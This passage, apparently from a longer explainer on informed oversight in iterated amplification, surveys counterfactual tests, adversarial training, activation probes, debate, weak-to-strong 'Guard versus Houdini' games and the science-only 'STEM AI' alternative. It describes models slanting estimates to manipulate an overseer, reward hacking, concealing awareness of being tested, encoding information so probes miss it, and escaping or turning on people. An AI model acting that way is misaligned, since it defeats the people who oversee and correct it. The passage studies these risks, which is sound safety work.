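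In a counterfactual test, the overseer changes one fact and sees whether the answer changes, so the test doesn't rely on what the model writes about its reasoning. For the bus, the team could ask for the estimate twice, telling the copy once that H cancels routes below fifty passengers and once that H cancels them below thirty. The number of passengers doesn't depend on H's rule, so if the estimate is forty under the first rule and twenty-five under the second, the copy is using what it knows about H to get the bus cancelled. The experiment that gave versions of o3 different beliefs about their grader was a more elaborate counterfactual test.

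This test seems the best reply to Garrabrant among Shah's tools, because it can catch manipulation without anyone having to identify it in the model's reasoning. It is easiest to apply to numbers. A good explanation should change with the listener, since an engineer and a cleaner need different things from it, so a change in emphasis is much weaker evidence of manipulation than a change in an estimate. The test also requires that the copy believe the altered fact and not realise it is being tested.

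In adversarial training, a person or another model searches for inputs on which the model behaves badly, and the developers train the model to behave well on those inputs. Some inputs that trigger bad behavior are impossible to find by searching. Shah described a model that behaves perfectly until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two primes. Nobody knows those factors, so nobody can test the model on them during training.

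Christiano proposed getting round this by letting the searcher describe a situation without producing it. The searcher could suggest "someone has factored RSA-2048", and the overseer would use what it could see of the model's workings to judge how the model would respond. The descriptions need limits, because no model can behave acceptably in "the situation where you have already killed everyone". Shah became more optimistic about adversarial training after reading this proposal but still thought a guarantee would be hard to get, because the search would have to find every weakness. Manipulation adds a further difficulty, because someone has to recognise a slanted report as a failure before anyone can train the model not to write it, and it is uncertain whether overseers can do this.

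### Reading a model's activations

Shah also hoped that researchers could look at the concepts a network has learned and perhaps notice when a "deception neuron" was active. Researchers have made more progress on this since 2021 than on the rest of his list. They study a language model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes between reading words and producing them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) notes that earlier tools for analysing activations produced outputs that were themselves hard to interpret.

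The newer method puts activations into words. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained two models as a pair. One describes an activation, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so the description has to contain the information needed to rebuild it. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before releasing it, and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. In a benchmark where AI auditors investigated a deliberately misaligned model, those with the tool did better than those without it.

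The descriptions also revealed traits that the model had inferred about the user, such as gender or occupation. This is progress toward distinguishing a model that is thinking about people from one that isn't, which Garrabrant thought possible. But the distinction is of little use to H, because a language model is thinking about people in almost any conversation. H would need to know whether the model's inferences about H affected the number forty.

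H would also be trusting the model that writes the descriptions. That model starts as a copy of the one under inspection, and its training doesn't directly reward it for writing faithful or even understandable descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods for this reason. An IDA team would face a similar problem if it asked one copy to explain what another was thinking. But Shah saw an advantage in that arrangement, because the overseeing team's tools can improve as the models do, while a person's ability to read activations won't.

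A probe is a simpler tool, a small detector trained to recognise one thing in the activations. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal when a model reward hacks, which means earning its reward by cheating at a task instead of doing it. The company built probes that detect the signal while the model works. This counts somewhat against Garrabrant's pessimism, because cheating and honest work can also produce results that look the same. But a slanted report may differ from a fair one only in emphasis, which is a smaller difference than that between cheating on a test and solving it. There may also be no signal to find if training has reinforced a misleading phrase by accident.

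Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* reported in January 2026 that the company's pre-release checks can catch a model trained to sabotage the company overtly. A copy that slants its estimates to please H would be much harder to catch.

Two leading research teams have stopped trying to explain everything a model does, at least for now. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems on which it could measure progress. Lindsey describes a similar change at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months. Anthropic already runs monitors that work by turning activations into text, but Lindsey's team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a main line of defence. The change in focus is only a limited setback for informed oversight, because Christiano's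 overseer has to know what information the model has, which is a narrower requirement than a full account of how the model works.

### Training the information away

Garrabrant had an idea for using a probe during training. He compared it with a way of stopping a credit-scoring model from discriminating by race. A probe tries to work out each applicant's race from the last layer of the scoring model, and developers train the scoring model to make the probe fail. He wanted something "like that, but for thinking about humans", and much better. In a simple version, training would reduce

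task error − λ × probe error

where λ sets how much importance the developers attach to confusing the probe. The probe meanwhile keeps training to reduce its own error.

A probe may fail to detect information that the model has. Suppose H favours one of two equal options. A model could store which one in two numbers, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, that match if H favours the first option and differ if H favours the second. A probe that reads only one of the numbers does no better than guessing, but the model can determine H's habit with certainty by comparing them. A stronger probe would find this, but further training might then lead the model to store the information in a form that the stronger probe couldn't read. Garrabrant thought a proper version would need a logical kind of mutual information, which nobody has yet worked out. Hobson thought a computable approximation of ordinary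 mutual information would be good enough.

Training against a probe also makes it less reliable as an audit, for the same reason that training on human approval makes human review less reliable. If a probe misses 10 per cent of manipulative models before developers train against it and 80 per cent afterwards, a clean result becomes much weaker evidence that a model isn't manipulative. Developers could keep some probes out of training and use them only for checking, provided that they don't keep adjusting the model until it passes those probes too.

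The method is harder to apply in IDA, because imitation training rewards the model for predicting H while the second half of the formula penalises it for containing information about H. The developers would have to choose which information the model may keep. It should probably keep the fact that H cares about hospital cleaners, but not the fact that H tends to skip the last page of a report. Nobody has a list of such habits, and H may be unaware of most of them.

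### Letting models argue

If H's team can't inspect a model's knowledge, a second model might be able to point out what the first left out. In debate, two models defend opposing answers and a judge decides which is right. If a copy answered forty, its opponent would be just as likely as the copy to find the ticket records that suggest four hundred, and would have a strong incentive to mention them.

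Beth Barnes and Christiano described a serious weakness of this method in 2020, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can offer a long argument with a flaw in it somewhere that neither side knows how to find. Say that the argument has 50 steps and that each has an independent 2 per cent chance of being wrong. The chance that the whole argument is sound is

0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36

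but the honest debater can't name a bad step, and every step that the judge looks at is 98 per cent likely to be fine. The judge may well accept a conclusion that is probably unsupported.

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras addressed this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One model, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims, and another, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then has to pick a probability it considers wrong and say whether it is too high or too low, and the debate moves on to that claim. The estimator can put 98 per cent on each of the 50 steps and 36 per cent on the conclusion without finding the flaw. If the prover doesn't know where the flaw is either, it has no good way to attack those numbers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an honest debater can win without much more computing power than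 its opponent. The proof assumes that the arguments are stable, so that small errors in the probabilities don't overturn the conclusion. It isn't clear how many important questions have stable arguments.

The judge's weaknesses remain. In its 2025 safety plan, Google DeepMind treats debate as one form of amplified oversight and suggests that if people make systematic errors of judgement, developers could model those errors and correct for them. That would be useful in IDA, but it would also create a detailed record of H's errors, which a manipulative model could exploit if it learned them. One critic of the plan complained that amplified oversight seems to assume alignment in many places, for example by supposing that developers can give a judge or a debater the goal of finding the truth.

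### How often weaker models catch stronger ones

Engels and colleagues measured oversight by having language models play four games, in which a "Guard" tries to stop or see through a "Houdini". They rated the players with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the Houdini's rating in a game is d points higher than the Guard's, the Guard's chance of winning is

1 / (1 + 10^(d/400))

or about 9 per cent for a gap of 400. They also gave each model a score for general ability, taken from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, and worked out how skill at each game rises with general ability. From this they estimated how often trusted models could oversee a target whose general score was 400 points higher, using the best number of intermediate steps.

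| Game | What the Guard has to do | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | As one of five villagers, help to identify the hidden enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Notice that a program contains a deliberate fault | 10.0% |
| Wargame | Keep a fictional AI from escaping its company | 9.4% |

Debate's score looks much better than it is, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time. The trends are more encouraging. Stronger models were better judges in most of the debate tests, but they weren't more successful as debaters. In the code game, being stronger helped the Houdinis more than it helped the Guards. The stronger Houdinis didn't hide their faults any better, but they won more often because more of the faults worked.

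The calculation is also relevant to whether IDA should take many small steps or a few large ones. At each step, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the next overseer, and every step has to succeed. The table applies the formula to a total gap of 400 points, assuming that each side gains one point of skill at the game for every point of general ability.

| Number of steps | Guard rated 400 points higher at equal ability | No advantage for either side |
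|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 9% |
| 2 | 58% | 6% |
| 3 | 56% | 3% |
| 4 | 52% | 2% |

Raising capability in small steps helps only if overseeing a model is easier than escaping oversight. IDA is meant to give the overseer this advantage by making the overseer a team of model copies directed by a person (H). If manipulating H is as easy as noticing manipulation, splitting the increase in capability into more rounds makes things worse.

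Engels and colleagues' estimates come from simple games. The Houdinis misbehaved because the researchers told them to, not because training had made them deceptive. A person would often have spotted the faulty code easily, and planning an escape in a story is very different from carrying one out. The debaters always opposed each other, whereas capable models might cooperate to mislead the judge. The researchers also tested single steps and multiplied the results, although a failure in one round of IDA could make failure in the next more likely. No person took part. The Guards judged only what their opponents wrote or did, and had none of the tools for reading activations that Shah was counting on.

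## The alternative of training systems that know little about people

Garrabrant doubted that overseers would ever learn to distinguish honest reasoning about people from manipulation, so he wanted researchers to study systems that don't reason about people at all. Such a system would work on physics, engineering or mathematics. Its developers would watch its reasoning and stop the system if it started reasoning about people.

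In the conversation that Bensinger published, Garrabrant thought it moderately likely that a very capable system would be much easier to align if its work didn't involve modelling people. He saw a small but real chance that such systems would be enough to "save the world". Most of the safety plans he knew resembled either IDA or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system starts out unsure what a person wants and learns by interacting with them. Both approaches involve modelling people, and he thought it plausible that both were mistakes.

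### A wider boundary

Garrabrant expected a ban on all reasoning about people to be easier to enforce than a ban on only bad reasoning about them. Suppose a monitor flags 95 per cent of the steps in which a system reasons about people and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others. A system that designs transistors takes 10,000 steps, and the only three that involve people are part of a plan to trick its overseers. The monitor would flag about 13 steps, few enough for the developers to investigate them all. A system that plans public transit might have to think about passengers in 3,000 of its 10,000 steps. The same monitor would flag nearly 2,900 steps, almost all of them honest work, and three steps from a plan to trick the overseers could look much like the rest.

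Systems that know little about people might also do less damage when developers make ordinary programming mistakes. *Thoughts on Human Models* describes a case in which developers accidentally reverse the sign of a system's goal, so that it minimises what it should maximise. A puzzle-solving system with this fault would be bad at puzzles, but a system with a detailed picture of what people value might work against those values. Shah wasn't convinced, because the argument assumes that developers install a fixed goal that nobody can correct later.

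It isn't obvious where the boundary should go. Someone in the audience asked Garrabrant about reasoning about decision-makers in general, without mentioning humans. A system could work out that somebody must be running it and try to manipulate them, whatever they were. Garrabrant found such reasoning less frightening than reasoning about humans but still frightening, and Shah agreed that it belonged outside the boundary. But Garrabrant didn't know whether a system could do anything very powerful without it. If it couldn't, he said, many plans would be doomed.

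### Hubinger's STEM AI

In 2020, Hubinger described a concrete version of this idea called STEM AI, in which developers would train a model only on abstract problems in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. They would use transparency tools to check that the model was never processing information about anything else. Without a detailed picture of human behaviour, it would be much less able to trick people.

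Hubinger didn't think the training objective was safe in itself. The best possible problem-solver would probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as more resources, and this would bring it into conflict with people. Safety would therefore depend on the sandbox, but a model that reasons only about permitted subjects could still build another model that reasons about forbidden ones. For example, a system asked for better chip-design software might write a program that learns from its users' reactions.

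He suggested two ways to close the gap. Developers could try to keep the model from containing any process that searches for ways to reach a goal. Or they could allow such processes but make sure they were all myopic, meaning they aimed only at the immediate answer and not at its later effects. He hoped either would be easier in a model that did not model people, because modelling an agent may make a model more like an agent itself.

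The transparency tools could be hard to build for such a model. The method that puts activations into words starts with a copy of the model being inspected, and a copy trained only on equations would have no language. Training a probe to detect thoughts about people requires examples of the model having them, which a well-confined model can't provide. Developers could train the probe on a separate copy that had been shown human data, but the probe might then fail on the original.

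A reader of the transcript suggested a compromise: a system that understands people only as well as a five-year-old does but can solve physical problems of any difficulty. That fits badly with *Thoughts on Human Models*, which argues that developers should model people very well or not at all, and should decide which at the start.

### Two kinds of risk

In IDA, a system learns from people how to reason. A system without that guidance has to find its own way of reasoning by trial and error, which Garrabrant compared to running evolution. This search covers a much wider range of methods, and the one it finds may be too alien for overseers to follow and may include goals that nobody chose. Shah said that without feedback on its process, the system's "process could be wild". Garrabrant admitted that, when Shah put it like that, this might be the larger of the two risks.

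With human guidance, the reasoning should be easier to follow, but overseers can no longer treat every thought about people as a warning sign. Garrabrant at first suggested that IDA might be the riskier approach, then said he wasn't confident about either. He concluded that the risks are "different in kind", so researchers should look for ways to reduce both. He also thought the risks of the science-only approach were more uncertain, so further study might show that they were lower than they looked.

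How much a second approach adds depends on the first one's chances. Say that the science-only approach has a 10 per cent chance of working and that the two succeed or fail independently. If IDA has a 50 per cent chance, the chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.55

so the second approach adds five percentage points to a fairly good position. If IDA has only a 5 per cent chance, the second approach raises the total from 5 to 14.5 per cent, nearly three times as much. Garrabrant had no plan that he thought likely to work, which puts him closer to the second case.

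Shah was closer to the first and wouldn't have accepted the 10 per cent. Considering whether the whole plan could succeed as well as its risks, he judged IDA "many orders of magnitude more likely to work", and by "many" he meant more than two. If IDA has a 50 per cent chance, the alternative has less than 0.5 per cent and adds at most a quarter of a percentage point to the overall chance of success. Shah therefore wanted a lot more work to go into oversight.

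### What such a system could be used for

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledged that it isn't clear how to put a system that knows nothing about people to good use. Even if it could prove any theorem or build things atom by atom, somebody would still have to turn a useful task into an exact specification, and the system couldn't fill in what they forgot to mention. If people could write such specifications, giving everyone access to the machine still wouldn't obviously lead to a future that people want. The system also would never be completely ignorant of people, because the tasks would reveal some information about whoever set them.

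Byrnes, who was in the audience, objected that an AI unable to deal with people seems uncompetitive and of little help in aligning other AI systems. Shah agreed that it would probably be uncompetitive. Hubinger was more hopeful about the economic value of STEM AI, since it might cure major diseases. But he noted that it was the only one of his 11 proposals that couldn't do alignment research, because aligning an AI with people requires thinking about people. Its inventions could also make powerful AI easier to build without making that AI safer.

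Garrabrant's answer was to use the system for a limited time to develop one or two technologies that would make a safer approach possible. As an example, he gave a plan he called silly, which was to turn Jupiter into a supercomputer, invent a way to scan brains, and run HCH with digital copies of real people. No model would have to imitate anyone, so nothing could go wrong in distillation, but HCH's own problems would remain. Hobson thought a small HCH would probably work but expected a large one to fill with "ultra-viral memes", much like the arguments that spread from copy to copy in IDA. Another participant, Joe Collman, pointed out that gaining power through technology doesn't make AI safe afterwards.

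The time limit also matters for Shah's main safety worry. He thought the science-only approach was less risky than IDA for a system somewhat smarter than people, because a system has to understand people to betray them successfully. He found the approach much more frightening for a vastly smarter system. If that system had its own goals, it might want more resources and so have reason to learn about the outside world and the people in it. It could learn very quickly and then turn on them. A system trained with IDA might at least be trying to do what people wanted.

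Garrabrant replied that he definitely didn't want to do this forever, and Shah was content to postpone the problem. The plan then depends on developers stopping in time. They may have little warning, because a system that can learn about people very quickly could do so between inspections.

### What capable systems have learned from

Garrabrant suggested that if nobody had worried about AI safety, the field would have stayed closer to the approach he recommended. Shah thought developers would have turned to human feedback anyway, because it is much easier than writing down a reward function. Garrabrant conceded that Shah was probably right. Shah also doubted that developers could train a system to reason well about science in general without learning from people, though he agreed that this was possible for some problems.

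Go was an early example. AlphaGo Zero taught itself without studying any human games, as Wikipedia's article *AlphaGo* notes, and its successor AlphaZero also learned chess and shogi. Hobson observed that a computer with unlimited computing power could solve such problems by brute force. Brute force would work only because the rules define success exactly.

Shah's example was AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which learned from protein data rather than ordinary text. Ho (2026), in *Building an AI Polymath*, credits specialised models like AlphaFold with revolutionising biology, but notes that most large scientific models remain tailored to one field or one type of data. Latent Space's *The Scientist and the Simulator* suggests that specialised models are still needed because reasoning in words is enough only in fields with plenty of theory, and elsewhere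 a model has to learn directly from the data.

In mathematics, specialised systems led for a while. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 scored 28 of 42 points on the problems of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, the equivalent of a silver medal. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) notes that experts first translated the problems into formal languages for them. AlphaProof also relied on human data, since it combined a pretrained language model with the kind of learning used in AlphaZero. In 2025, language models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores working in ordinary English.

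The research results of 2026 came mostly from general models. Claude Opus 4.6 found a general construction for an open problem about dividing a network into loops that each visit every point once, according to *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026). *Beyond Selected Breakthroughs* (2026) tested OpenAI's leading GPT models on 200 conjectures sampled from recent papers. The models proposed counterexamples to 70 and proofs of 55. About 105 of these 125 solutions (84 per cent) held up when language models reviewed them, although the solutions varied a lot in how much they contributed to mathematics.

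In October, OpenAI announced 377 results, including a proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which was then the most famous open problem in mathematics. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the full hypothesis. Claude and the GPT models learned from enormous amounts of human writing, so these results support Shah's guess that learning from people would be the easier way to make a system a good general scientist. They don't support the idea that a system can become one without human writing.

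They don't show that training without human text is impossible, because developers with so much text available had little reason to do without it. Ineffable Intelligence, founded by David Silver, who led reinforcement learning at DeepMind, is now trying. It raised $1.1 billion in April at a valuation of $5 billion (Kahn 2026, *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*). *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by its investors Huang and Lin, describes a system that will learn everything from its own experience, with "No pre-training. No imitation." If it works, it will be strong evidence that human data isn't necessary. But this isn't STEM AI, since the investors think the system could rediscover language as well as science. It would have the risk of a wide search without the protection of a sandbox.

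The two Riemann proofs also complicate the comparison of risks. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026), the proof of the weaker result combines well-known ideas, and number theorists have been working through it. But Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof of the full hypothesis passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, 2026). Learning from human writing evidently doesn't guarantee reasoning that people can follow. IDA might do better because H would judge the steps during training, but that advantage weakens the more H has to rely on copies to read them.

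Mathematicians trust the unreadable proof because Alpöge released it as 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof with several checking programs. Claude knows a great deal about people, but none of that knowledge helps it get a false proof past a sound checker. For questions like this, developers can audit answers independently without keeping the model ignorant of its judges. However, the check covers the proof but not anything else a model might do while looking for one, and few questions about transit systems can be written in Lean.

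Garrabrant's proposal depends on a monitor being able to keep a very capable AI scientist from reasoning about people. None of these systems tested this, because Go and protein folding don't lead a system to reason about people. Restricting a general language model to physics would limit what it works on but wouldn't remove what it already knows about people.
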